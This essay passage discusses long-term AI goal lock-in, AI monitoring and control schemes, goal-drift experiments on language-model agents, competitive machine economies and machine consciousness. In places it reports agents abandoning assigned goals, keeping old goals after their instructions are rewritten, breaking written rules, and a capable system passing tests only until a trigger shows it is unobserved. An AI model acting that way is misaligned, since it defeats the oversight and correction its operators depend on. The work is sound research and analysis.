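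They argue only that this is feasible, and say little about whether anyone would do it. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could last that long without growing or inventing anything. They define lock-in broadly. A feature of the future is locked in once the range of ways it could turn out has shrunk a great deal, so human extinction counts. According to *What is lock-in*, Riedel had earlier used a narrower definition that required a singleton with stable values.

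Finnveden and colleagues consider founders who succeed in giving AI systems the goals they intended, and don't discuss what would happen after a hostile takeover. But a successor civilisation could use the same methods to preserve goals that nobody intended, as long as its members wanted to keep them.

### Why human institutions change

Human rulers die, and their successors often want something different. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession did more than anything else to change the ideology of the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also cite an estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, so ageing may matter less than Caplan's view suggests.

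Outsiders end many regimes early. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish invaded, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. A regime can also fall because its own soldiers join a coup. Even if it survives these threats, its founding texts outlive everyone who could explain them. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a technology they never imagined, so later readers have to decide for themselves.

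### How machines could avoid these changes

Finnveden and colleagues propose storing an institution's values as AI minds. Before the founding, the founders would discuss their values at length with one or more AI systems, working through many awkward cases. Whenever a new dilemma arose, the institution would start a fresh copy of the original mind, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay for Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

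A fresh copy would have had no experiences since the founding that could have changed its values. But the explanation might change them, and the order in which the copy heard the facts might affect its ruling. The institution would therefore start several copies, brief each one differently and have them discuss the case.

Most jobs need more memory than this allows. An engineer who forgot everything each morning would never finish redesigning a power station. The institution would let workers in these jobs keep learning, but other systems that had learned less would supervise them and test them in simulated crises. If the technology allowed, the supervisors would also inspect the workers' internal computations for signs of changed aims. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that if AI systems can be harmed, treating them this way could be a moral catastrophe.

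The institution would also need enough power to prevent revolt. Finnveden and colleagues imagine one that dominates the world's armies and economy and can produce as many loyal agents as it likes. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, which together probably matched or exceeded a human brain's computing power. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that a rich future economy could afford to have an AI system watch every person all day. With humanity gone, the institution would need to watch only other AI systems, though it might have to ban any that were cleverer than the watchers. It would mainly need to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or escaping into space.

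Natural disasters look easier to handle. The institution could keep copies around the world of everything it needed, and use nuclear power if dust from an asteroid impact blocked the Sun for years. But it would have to duplicate chip factories as well as files, or it would still depend on one place.

### How many copies would be enough

Storing the founding mind without loss is the easiest part to calculate. Suppose the mind takes up 10^12 bits (125 gigabytes), and each bit in each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of flipping every year. A single copy would pick up about a million errors in its first year.

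With several copies, a machine could compare them once a year and, wherever they differed, write the majority's value into all of them. An error would then survive only if most of the copies had the same bit wrong in the same year. For an odd number of copies n, the expected number of uncorrected errors per year is approximately

E = N × C(n, k) × p^k

where N is the number of bits, p is the yearly chance of an error, k is the smallest majority, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of n. With five copies, the smallest majority is three, and there are ten ways to choose it. E is therefore 10^12 × 10 × 10^-18, or 10^-5, which is one error in 100,000 years.

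| Copies | Uncorrected errors per year | Average time between errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 32 seconds |
| 3 | 3 | 4 months |
| 5 | 10^-5 | 100,000 years |
| 7 | 3.5×10^-11 | 29 billion years |
| 9 | 1.3×10^-16 | 8×10^15 years |

Nine copies would typically go more than half a million times the present age of the universe without an error. But the yearly repairs are essential. If the machine compared five copies only once every thousand years, each bit would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong by then, and about 10,000 errors would remain uncorrected each time.

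Every figure in the table also assumes that the copies fail independently. Finnveden and colleagues think this is fair for small hardware faults but not for something like a meteor strike, so they would spread the copies around the world. Distance doesn't protect against a flaw in software that every site uses. If a faulty repair program writes the same mistake into every copy once every 10,000 years on average, the average time between errors can't be longer than 10,000 years, however many copies there are. To last a million years, the civilisation would need shared failures to happen less than once in a million years, and a few decades of testing couldn't establish that.

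Votes among minds have the same weakness. If each of nine judges independently had a 1 per cent chance of falling for a bad argument, a majority would fall for it about once in 80 million cases. But an argument that fools one copy of a mind will probably fool the other eight, so the majority's chance of being fooled could be close to 1 per cent. Briefing the copies differently would make them less alike. Nine different minds would be safer still, but somebody would have to decide which differences from the founding mind were harmless.

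Shared randomness can also cause failure. *Break Step* (2026) repeatedly trained language models on their own output. When every generation reused the same random numbers, the output collapsed into templates. With fresh random numbers, five of the eight models still drifted, though slowly, and the other three lost coherence within three generations.

### When a perfectly stored goal stops making sense

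A civilisation could keep its goal unchanged and still not know what the goal required. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic or clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer refer to anything in its ontology, or model of what exists. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

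De Blanc tests a solution on a much simpler case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. Then it learns there are five squares. De Blanc's program searches for a translation between the old and new models that lets each predict the other's results as closely as possible. The program matches the old right-hand end with the new one, so the agent should stand there, as most people would expect.

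The ends are easy to match because the agent can see when it has reached them. The middle one of the five squares corresponds about equally to the second and third of the original four. If the goal had been to stand on the third square from the left, the same translation would give full value to the fourth of the five squares and about half value to the middle one. That is a reasonable compromise, but the original goal is no reason to prefer it to counting three squares from the left. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would be impractical for large models.

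A civilisation with the goal of protecting sentient beings would face a much harder case if its scientists concluded that sentience was several unrelated processes, some of them present in thermostats. The institution could restart the founding mind and teach it the new science, but Finnveden and colleagues recognise that it may then be hard to tell value drift from a sensible response to new information.

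One warning sign Finnveden and colleagues suggest is that a less-informed copy rejects a fair summary of what a better-informed copy wants. Another is that copies reach different conclusions after hearing the same arguments in a different order. The less-informed copy might simply be wrong, as a classical physicist might be about quantum mechanics. If the disagreement continued, a cautious institution could avoid the subject. They note that even incoherent values could last if nobody did the philosophy that would reveal the problem.

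### Trusting a better successor

If the civilisation wanted more capable minds, its existing ones would have to decide whether to trust them. Finnveden and colleagues think testing works best when the testers are at least as capable as the system they are testing, because they can then spot any clue that would reveal the test. A more capable system might behave well only until it was sure the test was over. For example, it could wait for someone to show it the prime factors of a particular enormous number, which it could check by multiplying them. Testers who couldn't find the factors could never simulate that moment.

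They suggest making each new system only slightly more capable and giving several testers more time to check its decisions. But small changes can add up: if each generation kept 99.9 per cent of the founders' decisions it inherited and never restored any that had been abandoned, only about 37 per cent would remain after a thousand generations. *SAHOO* (2026), which proposes safeguards for AI systems that improve themselves, therefore measures drift from the original model instead of the most recent one. This would reveal the accumulated change, but the founding mind might struggle to judge a system a thousand improvements ahead of it.

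Inspecting the training material might not be enough either. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a model that initially refused harmful requests. Researchers repeatedly trained it on its own safe answers while giving it a harmless cue, and over successive rounds it became increasingly misaligned on a wide range of harmful requests.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, claim that an isolated society of AI systems can't keep improving itself and also keep its original alignment with human values. In their model, each generation learns only from the previous one's output. They write π* for the original standard, Θ_t for the state of the whole society in generation t, and I for how much information the state contains about the standard. They then show that

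I(π*; Θ_{t+1}) ≤ I(π*; Θ_t)

so the society can never gain information about the standard. But the inequality allows the amount to stay the same. If the society's state includes a perfect copy of the founding mind, as Finnveden and colleagues propose, it need not lose any. The result is more worrying for a society that has lost its original, because no amount of internal discussion could restore the missing information.

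Distant copies of the civilisation might also disagree. Finnveden and colleagues prefer to have a central authority interpret the goal, because even an arbitrary ruling works if everyone follows it. That becomes difficult once settlements are light-years apart and have to make their own decisions. The founders could write a procedure for settling differences in advance, but two settlements that had resolved an ontological crisis differently might disagree about what the procedure meant. Copies can conflict even without drift if their goal refers to themselves, as when two copies of a person who wanted to be happy each want their own happiness.

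### Goal drift in present-day agents

Researchers have begun to measure whether language models keep their goals over long tasks. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models each manage a simulated share portfolio. They gave each model a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, then sent it news stories and emails that favoured profit. None of the messages contained a direct order to change the goal.

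Each agent's drift score measured how far its investments under pressure differed from those it made without pressure. An agent that put 80 per cent of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure would score 0.2. When profit was the goal and the messages favoured low emissions, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the agents that profit was their "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift.

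In a harder version, agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated trading quarters. Agents drifted more often by failing to sell old shares than by buying new ones that conflicted with the goal. A civilisation might drift in the same way, by leaving old machinery running for a purpose it no longer had.

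Arike and colleagues suspected that agents were copying patterns in their own history. They tested this by replacing the agents' earlier replies with meaningless sentences, and drift increased with the number of these examples. Drift was much smaller when they replaced the whole earlier phase with one token repeated to the same length. They call the evidence only suggestive, because most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant.

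Newer models drift less under the original pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over thirty steps in any model they tested except GPT-4o mini. But when newer models took over a portfolio and message history from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, many of them continued its behaviour. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. This is a problem for an institution that relies on restored minds, because even a perfect backup has to learn about the present from records, which may have been left by an agent that had drifted.

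In another test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the agents' instructions partway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that didn't reason first kept pursuing the old goal. This suggests that a long record of past decisions can outweigh the instructions meant to govern them, even though the result looks like the stability a founder would want.

Trained values can also outweigh the text. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave programming agents a written rule and twelve tasks, with comments in the code arguing against the rule. When the rule put speed ahead of security, GPT-5 mini followed it at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task. It drifted little when the rule favoured security. If founders wrote a constitution that conflicted with the values they had trained into their AI systems, the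 systems might therefore come to break the constitution.

Memory is another weak point. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found that safety alignment could degrade as agents accumulated memories. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found that agents lost standing rules when software summarised their history to save space, and that keeping the exact text of the rules in view restored compliance. Both findings support the proposal to store the founding values word for word and reset workers often.

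In these experiments, researchers mostly gave models their goals in writing. Arike and colleagues warn that goals acquired in training may behave differently. Their longest runs also contained only about as much text as a novel, so they can't show how often an agent would drift over a million years, or whether its supervisors would notice.

### How a short reign could become a long one

A civilisation could start with an imperfect system for preserving its goals. MacAskill imagines a government that can very probably hold power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, and uses those to secure the next forty. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. If the terms kept doubling, a regime would need seventeen of them to pass a million years. With a 10 per cent risk of losing power in every term, it would have about a 17 per cent chance of surviving all seventeen. If the risk started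 at 10 per cent and halved each term, that chance would be about 81 per cent. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on the regime getting better at holding power as its terms get longer.

MacAskill answers the objection that society has always changed by comparing history to a roulette wheel, which spins unpredictably but always stops. He expects several causes of change to disappear. AI rulers need not die, and a civilisation that designs its own members can choose what they will want. Inventions would stop disrupting society once there was nothing important left to invent. Even if no single power ruled everything, rival powers might hold the same territory forever if defence were much easier than attack.

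Finnveden and colleagues add that a civilisation with a constant yearly chance of entering a stable state will almost certainly enter one if it lasts long enough. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance would be about 63 per cent within a thousand years. But the yearly chance needn't be constant, since a civilisation might become more careful about permanent decisions as it learned how to make them. Holden Karnofsky had earlier identified lock-in as a weak point in his own argument for the importance of this century, and called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" (*Weak point in “most important century”*, Cold Takes). MacAskill, and Finnveden and colleagues, have since supplied much of the missing detail, but their case is still stronger on how lock-in could work than on how likely it is.

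### Whether it would create anything new

A civilisation can most reliably prevent drift by avoiding anything unfamiliar, but it might then just repeat itself. Finnveden and colleagues say that an institution sufficiently afraid of drift could halt philosophy, technological progress and eventually all social change. Its robots would go on replacing chips and repairing power stations, but its judges would never hear a new kind of case. MacAskill suggests that moral ideas could also stagnate less deliberately, because moral progress may depend on new minds that grow up without too much pressure to share their elders' views. A civilisation that chose its members' values might never produce such minds.

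Fixed goals don't require fixed behaviour. A civilisation whose goal was to prove theorems would have to keep proving new ones. MacAskill notes that a locked-in society could still go through changes such as cycles of boom and bust, and that its values could include a procedure for revising those values. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution that resists all change except what comes from voting or moral reflection. They also allow that thoughtful institutions with very different starting points might end up behaving in much the same way. If so, only institutions that avoided such thinking could preserve their differences.

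*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2025) studies models that repeatedly train on their own output after two groups have selected what to keep. It proves that, in its class of selection methods, no process can at once preserve diversity, give both groups equal influence and make the outcome independent of the starting point. A locked-in civilisation wants its future to depend on its starting point, so this theorem doesn't require it to give up diversity either.

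It would have plenty of new music to find. Twelve notes can make about 2×10^32 different thirty-note melodies, even ignoring rhythm. Playing them all at a billion a second would take about 7.5×10^15 years, almost as long as nine copies of the founding mind would typically go without an error. Most of the melodies would be bad, but even a tiny fraction of them would provide new music for millions of years. If the founders had also fixed what counted as good music, though, the civilisation could keep finding melodies it liked without ever learning to like a different kind.

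## A competitive machine economy in which nobody feels anything

A civilisation with fixed goals can spend millions of years on melodies only if no rival uses that time to overtake it. If many AI systems outlived humanity and none could overrule the others, those that devoted the largest share of their resources to growth might gradually crowd out the rest. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes how this process could lead to a rich and technically brilliant society in which nobody is conscious. He doesn't predict this outcome, but uses it to challenge the comfortable belief that evolution will keep producing valuable things because it has produced minds and knowledge so far.

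### Bostrom's two scenarios

One scenario begins with *uploads*, working digital copies of human brains. Researchers learn to separate the parts of an upload, or modules, that handle arithmetic, language or planning, and to connect them to modules from other uploads. An upload then has no reason to know arithmetic, because it can rent a module that does its accounts better. Later it rents a language module to put its thoughts into words, and an executive module to run its personal life. Some uploads still do these things themselves, but they are less efficient and get outcompeted. Eventually the economy consists of modules buying services from one another, and nothing in it resembles a person. AI systems that outlast humanity could start closer to this outcome, since many agents already hand arithmetic to a calculator and subtasks to other models.

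Bostrom thinks most people would value such networks only if they were conscious. A company can be more complicated than any of its employees, but people shut it down without remorse when it no longer benefits anyone. If the networks weren't conscious either, they would form what he calls an "uninhabited society", however much they produced. He compares it to a Disneyland with no children in *Superintelligence* (2014). He doesn't object to silicon, so a society of conscious machines would count as inhabited.

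This scenario might not happen, for technical reasons. An arithmetic module might work well only with a language module made to fit it, and both might need a matching executive module. The most efficient unit would then be something like a whole human mind. Bostrom sees no strong reason to expect this, because human minds may be a good design only for brains that can't copy their parts or send large amounts of data to one another.

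In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only drab, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. People enjoy jokes, dancing and friendship because those tastes once helped their ancestors, but the tastes may not help anyone in a machine economy. If art comes mostly from a drive to signal to others, as Astral Codex Ten suggested, it might survive wherever machines still needed to signal. Bostrom doubts it. Many showy displays in nature exist to attract mates, and software can copy itself without a mate. A machine could also hire an auditor to inspect a rival's code instead of relying on the rival's displays. And some signals are pure waste, like the potlatch ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

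The workers might at least enjoy the drudgery. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to part of Bostrom's book, lists his reasons for and against this. Selection would favour minds that like working, and injury and other current causes of misery would be gone. But happiness would last only if it improved the work, and it isn't obvious that it would.

### Hanson's economy of copied minds

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a competitive machine economy in far more detail and finds it much less bleak. He assumes that engineers can scan a human brain and run a working model of it, which he calls an *em*. Employers can train one em and copy it a million times. Once about a thousand people have become ems and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds are available, he expects competition from copies willing to work for less to push almost all wages down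 to within about four times the cost of the hardware that runs a worker.

Ems might work twelve hours of each day as they experience it. Short-lived copies would do most of the work. A worker would make them at the start of its day, and they would retire or end by the close of it. Most wages would go to about a thousand clans, each made up of all the copies of one person. The economy might double every few weeks. Biological people would still live comfortably on the margins, so this isn't yet a successor civilisation, but they would do so little of the work that the economy could presumably continue without them.

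Hanson says the ems would be poor but not hungry, ill or in pain. They would spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings, and many would still be religious and fall in love. Most would think it good to be an em. *Superintelligence 18* quotes him asking people who dislike this future to look at it from the ems' point of view before disowning them, since foragers also criticised farmers, and farmers criticised industrial society. This is fair advice about ems, but it doesn't help with Bostrom's modules, which may not have a point of view.

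The two accounts differ mainly because Hanson assumes that brains stay too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise them usefully, so ems keep human habits, including unprofitable ones. Bostrom's outsourcing starts once brains are understood well enough to reorganise. Hanson's economy could be a stage on the way to Bostrom's. Hanson extrapolates, very roughly, that the em era might last only a year or two, which would be one or two thousand years for ems running at a thousand times human speed, the speed he thinks typical.

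Even without new kinds of mind, employers could choose which people to copy. A 2016 critique of the book, published on the economics site Econlib, suggests they would pick the most robot-like people available, humble workaholics with little personal life. If they did, much of what Hanson writes about love and friendship would be nearly the opposite of the truth. A reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 18* makes a similar argument about comfort, saying that ems who cared about their surroundings would lose out to ems who didn't, to the extent that caring distracted them. Hanson replies that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting. The competitive pressure depends on how much working time the surroundings take up, and would be very small for a virtual beach that took a billionth of a worker's time.

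### What selection needs

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection applies to AI as well as to living things. It requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. AI systems could easily meet all three conditions. They wouldn't need to reproduce, because new systems could imitate successful old ones, and many generations might pass within minutes.

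Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information to the detriment of others, whether or not it intends to. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear. Likewise, an AI that refuses to break the law would tend to do worse than one that only avoids getting caught.

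Hendrycks is mainly worried about how AI systems would treat people, which is no longer an issue once humanity has ended. His view of how they would treat one another is milder. Systems that meet repeatedly can trade favours, and related systems have a further reason to help each other. Biologists express that reason as Hamilton's rule, by which a tendency to help relatives spreads if

r × B > C

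where B is the benefit to the relative, C is the cost to the helper and r measures how closely they are related. For human siblings r is one half. For exact copies it is 1, so any sacrifice that helps another copy more than it costs would spread. A clan of copies could therefore be remarkably peaceful, and its members might switch themselves off to free a chip for a copy that needed it more. But Hendrycks notes that selection between groups tends to make them kind to members and vicious to outsiders, as chimpanzees are. The competition would move from individuals to lineages.

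The Price equation, on which Hendrycks relies, shows why accurate copying wouldn't stop it. If z is the share of its income that a lineage spends on art, and w is the factor by which it grows in a year, the average share changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

where a bar marks an average. The last part measures changes within lineages, such as copying errors, and error-correcting codes can bring it close to zero. The first part measures whether lineages that spend more on art grow faster or slower than the others. It stays negative for as long as lineages differ and art costs them growth. Bostrom makes the same point without the algebra when he says that preventing mutations is useless if the original population already contains some members who would happily give up leisure to multiply.

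The simulated towns couldn't test any of this, because none of them ever added an agent.

### Two lineages and 10^80 atoms

Selection also needs time, and a growing economy may run out of room before it has done much. Suppose two lineages each begin with a single atom, which is absurd but gives selection the longest possible run. One grows by 10 per cent a year. The other spends a little on art and grows by 9.9 per cent. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, and the thrifty lineage would reach that number after

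ln(10^80) / ln(1.1) ≈ 1,930 years

By then it would lead by (1.1/1.099)^1930, or about 5.8 to one. The art lovers would still have about 15 per cent of the two lineages' combined wealth, enough to pay for a great deal of art.

The result depends heavily on how much growth the art costs.

| Growth of the lineage with art | Thrifty lineage's lead after 1,930 years | Share left to the lineage with art |
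|---|---|---|
| 9.99% | 1.2 to 1 | 46% |
| 9.9% | 5.8 to 1 | 15% |
| 9% | 46 million to 1 | 0.000002% |
| 5% | 10^39 to 1 | effectively nothing |

The lead is roughly 10^(80s), where s is the fraction of its growth that the lineage gives up. The speed of growth drops out of this formula, so an economy that doubled every few weeks would fill the universe much sooner but end with the same lead. A more realistic start helps the art lovers. If both lineages began with about 3×10^40 atoms each, roughly as many as there are in everything people have built, the final lead would be only 2.4 to one. (No real civilisation could keep up this growth for long, because in 1,930 years even light travels only 1,930 light-years.)

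A pessimist can reply that competition could continue after growth stops. If the lineages could still take resources from each other, and making art still put them at the same small disadvantage each year, a difference too small to matter during the expansion would become decisive. The lineages without art would lead by about 50,000 to one after another ten thousand years and by about 10^40 to one after a hundred thousand.

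That depends on whether property is safe. If owners can defend what they have using few resources, a lineage that spends half its income on music loses only the money it spends. Bostrom accepts that the art lovers might survive this way, with their share of the population shrinking but their numbers not falling. He would still call this a disaster, because their rivals would have used up resources that could have supported much more of what he values.

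### Saving the art for later

The art-loving lineage could also keep up with its rival by growing at 10 per cent too and making no art until there was nothing left to claim. It would then own half of everything. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, makes a similar argument about civilisations that spread through space. A self-replicating probe must already carry a huge amount of technical knowledge, so an instruction to create happy lives at the end might add only a billionth to its data and, he suggests, might slow it by a trillionth. Over ten billion light-years, it would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind a probe built only to spread, far less than it could lose by chance along the way.

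Shulman's reply depends on there being a limit to the territory civilisations can reach. If the supply of empty galaxies were endless, even a trillionth would eventually be decisive, but the expansion of the universe puts all but a limited region out of reach. The reply also depends on each side being able to hold what it has claimed. If settled systems were hard to defend, both civilisations might have to put all their resources into weapons for ever.

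The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano claims more generally that selection favours patience over selfishness. Instrumental convergence implies that anyone with aims for the far future has reason to compete for resources now. Evolution has produced creatures with selfish drives because animals rarely plan that far ahead and can't pass their aims to their young intact, but machines could do both. He expects those who care about what happens in a thousand years to gain influence over that time, much as patient investors end up with more money. He therefore expects the future to be more altruistic than the present.

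*Should we expect the future to be good* breaks Christiano's argument into three premises and disputes it. It objects, among other things, that people with good values might gain most of the influence and still fail to make the future go well. The argument is also weaker for a world without people, because Christiano's optimism draws on what he thinks people want once their short-term interests drop out. A paperclip maximiser is as patient as an altruist, so selection for patience would not favour the altruist.

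Conscious experience is harder to postpone than art. If conscious minds took more resources to run, a lineage that postponed its other goals in order to expand would have to do without them until the expansion ended, and leave instructions for unconscious systems to bring them back. Until then, there would be no one to care whether the plan succeeded. Its success would depend on how accurately those systems interpreted the instructions, and a mistranslated word might leave a galaxy of machines that followed the instructions literally but felt nothing.

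### Ending the contest

Bostrom thinks only a singleton, a single power with no outside rivals, could reliably protect what he values. If one of several competing powers subsidised art and conscious minds, it would grow more slowly than the others and eventually have to end the subsidy. It might do so much earlier if it foresaw this. Lock-in would also end the competition, and it could protect art or experience if the goals that became fixed had room for them.

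The singleton wouldn't need to forbid outsourcing, which might be the best way to do many jobs. Bostrom suggests taxing it and subsidising minds of the kind worth having. The tax could be very small. In the two-lineage example, an annual tax of about 0.09 per cent on the thrifty lineage's property would cancel its advantage. Unconscious machines might benefit conscious ones, as long as they added more to total wealth than they took.

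Bostrom gives several reasons why agents who valued conscious minds might not pay for them without a government. More productive agents could steal from these agents or rig the laws. Their own values could change over time. And if a million agents each wanted conscious life to continue, each might leave the others to pay for it. This last problem seems less serious for a clan of copies, because each copy would know that the others would probably make the same decision it did.

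Bostrom also describes a way for the weaker side to survive an outright war. The war wouldn't have to divide agents who valued experience from those who didn't, and coalitions might recruit members from both groups. If machines could inspect each other's minds and bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some of the less efficient agents could join the winning side and hold it to its promises afterwards. This would amount to forming a singleton in a wasteful and dangerous way.

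### Whether useful machines would feel anything

Competition can remove experience only if machines can do the same work without it. If every system able to run a power station had to feel something, even strong selection would leave a society of machines that feel. If experience were optional but used no extra resources, competition would not select against it, though a redesign could still remove it by accident. Bostrom's uninhabited society is most likely if experience is optional and designs without it use fewer resources.

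*Functionalism* is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. Pain, for example, might be the state that injury causes and that makes a creature protect itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supports this view with a case much like Bernal's replacement of brain cells, in which a surgeon swaps a person's neurons one at a time for chips that respond exactly as the neurons did. The person still talks about the taste of coffee as before, and it is hard to believe that the taste gradually fades without the person noticing. Another critique of Hanson's book on Econlib (2016) raises the question of why mere simulations would be conscious at all. A functionalist would answer that consciousness depends on how a brain is organised, and that an em is organised the same way.

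The answer doesn't carry over to machines in general. A functionalist can say that two systems give the same outputs but only one is conscious, because they work differently inside. Bostrom's modules would have lost the organisation that makes the argument about ems persuasive. Functionalists therefore need a theory of which internal processes matter for consciousness, and there are several such theories. The last column below is a guess at how each process would fare under competition.

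| Theory | A state is conscious when | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | a shared store with limited room broadcasts it to many specialised systems | Broadcasting helps with unfamiliar problems, but better data links might remove the limit |
| Higher-order | the system represents itself as being in that state | Probably survives, since machines must notice when their own beliefs or sensors are unreliable |
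| Recurrent processing | later stages of perception feed back into earlier ones | Helps with unclear images, but takes extra time |
| Attention schema | it forms part of the system's simplified model of its own attention | Survives if the model helps to direct attention |

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues turned theories like these into a method in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They drew up 14 indicators, such as whether a system has a workspace with limited capacity and whether it monitors the reliability of its own perceptions, and looked for them in the design of existing systems. They assumed for this purpose that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. They concluded that no system of the time seemed to be conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the indicators. Butlin and a partly different group updated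 the account in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), which treats the indicators as evidence that should raise or lower confidence by degrees that a system is conscious.

This method has the great advantage of not relying on a model's self-reports, which Szeider found depend heavily on the history the model is given. But the indicators are only as good as the theories behind them, and researchers disagree widely about those theories.

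In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported signs that an AI model has something like a global workspace, a feature that one leading theory, workspace theory, connects with consciousness. How much this should change anyone's mind depends on what they already thought of the theory. Suppose someone gives functionalism an even chance of being true, gives workspace theory a 30 per cent chance of being the correct version if it is, and thinks every other theory rules the model out. Even if they were certain that the model had the workspace, they should be only 15 per cent confident that it was conscious. The finding doesn't show that workspace theory is true, that anything in the model feels good or bad, or that later models would keep the feature after centuries of competition.

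In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider gives a reason to think such machines might not be conscious: people seem to need conscious attention mostly for things they haven't mastered. Learner drivers have to think about every movement of the clutch, while experienced drivers can get home with hardly any memory of the road. A superintelligence might be an expert at everything, and so might never need slow, attentive thinking. This is only a suggestion, and it is weakest when a civilisation meets something new. Machines that had to relearn chipmaking from old textbooks would be beginners for decades, but a civilisation that had deliberately stopped anything new from happening might have much less use for consciousness.

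Selection could also eliminate music and friendship from an economy but preserve a great deal of pain, because signals that something has gone wrong are useful in almost any machine. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* warns that small programs inside a large AI might resemble the brain's pain processes closely enough to suffer, and that an AI concerned with profit or power would run them anyway. Leaving aside happiness and the possible effects of compromise, the essay estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents.

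The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that computation is enough to produce consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness is probably tied to being alive. He thinks the brain's most basic task is to predict and regulate the state of the body, and that feelings are how we experience that regulation. He also argues that what the brain does depends on the chemistry of its cells, so there may be no separate program to copy. A simulated hurricane doesn't make anything wet, and a simulated brain might likewise produce no experience. Functionalists reply that a brain is more like a calculator, since a simulated calculator really does add. No experiment has settled whether a simulated brain would have experiences.

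If Seth is right that ordinary computers have no experience, Hanson's ems and Bostrom's modules would never have felt anything, so competition would have no experience to remove. A self-sufficient population of machines would resemble living things in having to maintain and rebuild itself. But a robot that replaces a worn chip is very different from a cell, which continually makes its own parts. The tiny, partly biological machines that Cotra mentions as a way to do without factories would be more like cells, and on Seth's view they would be better candidates for feeling something than the data centres they served.

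## Spreading through space, and the physical limits on lasting

A machine civilisation that never leaves Earth can't outlast the planet. The Sun is slowly growing brighter, and in about 1.1 billion years the Earth will be too hot for complex life. Machines might survive longer, but in roughly five billion years the Sun will swell into a red giant and scorch or swallow the Earth.

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) argues that a civilisation with a single star could use surprisingly few resources to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy it will ever be able to reach. The paper imagines humans starting the project, but the probes need no people aboard, and AI and robots could do all the work. The plan assumes that engineers will eventually be able to reproduce anything that happens in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task that people can.

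### Taking Mercury apart

The launches need a lot of energy, so the first step is to build a *Dyson swarm*, a huge number of separate mirrors and solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. The material comes from Mercury. Robots begin with one square kilometre of solar panels there and use a tenth of the power to throw rock into space. Only half of the rock is usable, and factories take five years to turn it into collectors and put them in the right orbits. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining.

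On these figures, a square kilometre of collectors can lift about a billion kilograms of rock a year, enough for roughly 130 square kilometres of new collectors, so the five-year delay is the main limit on growth. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years, with most of the loss in the last four. Half its mass would be enough to surround the Sun with an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. The exact figures matter little because the collectors multiply so quickly. If each one lifted only a tenth as much rock, dismantling the planet would still take only about fifty years.

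### Launching the probes

The swarm would power fixed launchers, such as coilguns, which use magnets to accelerate a probe along a barrel. The probe then needs fuel only to stop. Its payload is a replicator, the part that builds copies of itself on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg put the replicator's mass at 30 grams, including its AI and robot arms. They point out that an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram, is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making acorns. Their upper limit is a cautious design from 1980 that weighs 500 tonnes and takes 500 years to copy itself.

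Stopping is the hard part. For a rocket near the speed of light, c, the change in speed is

Δv = c × tanh((u/c) × ln(m0/m1))

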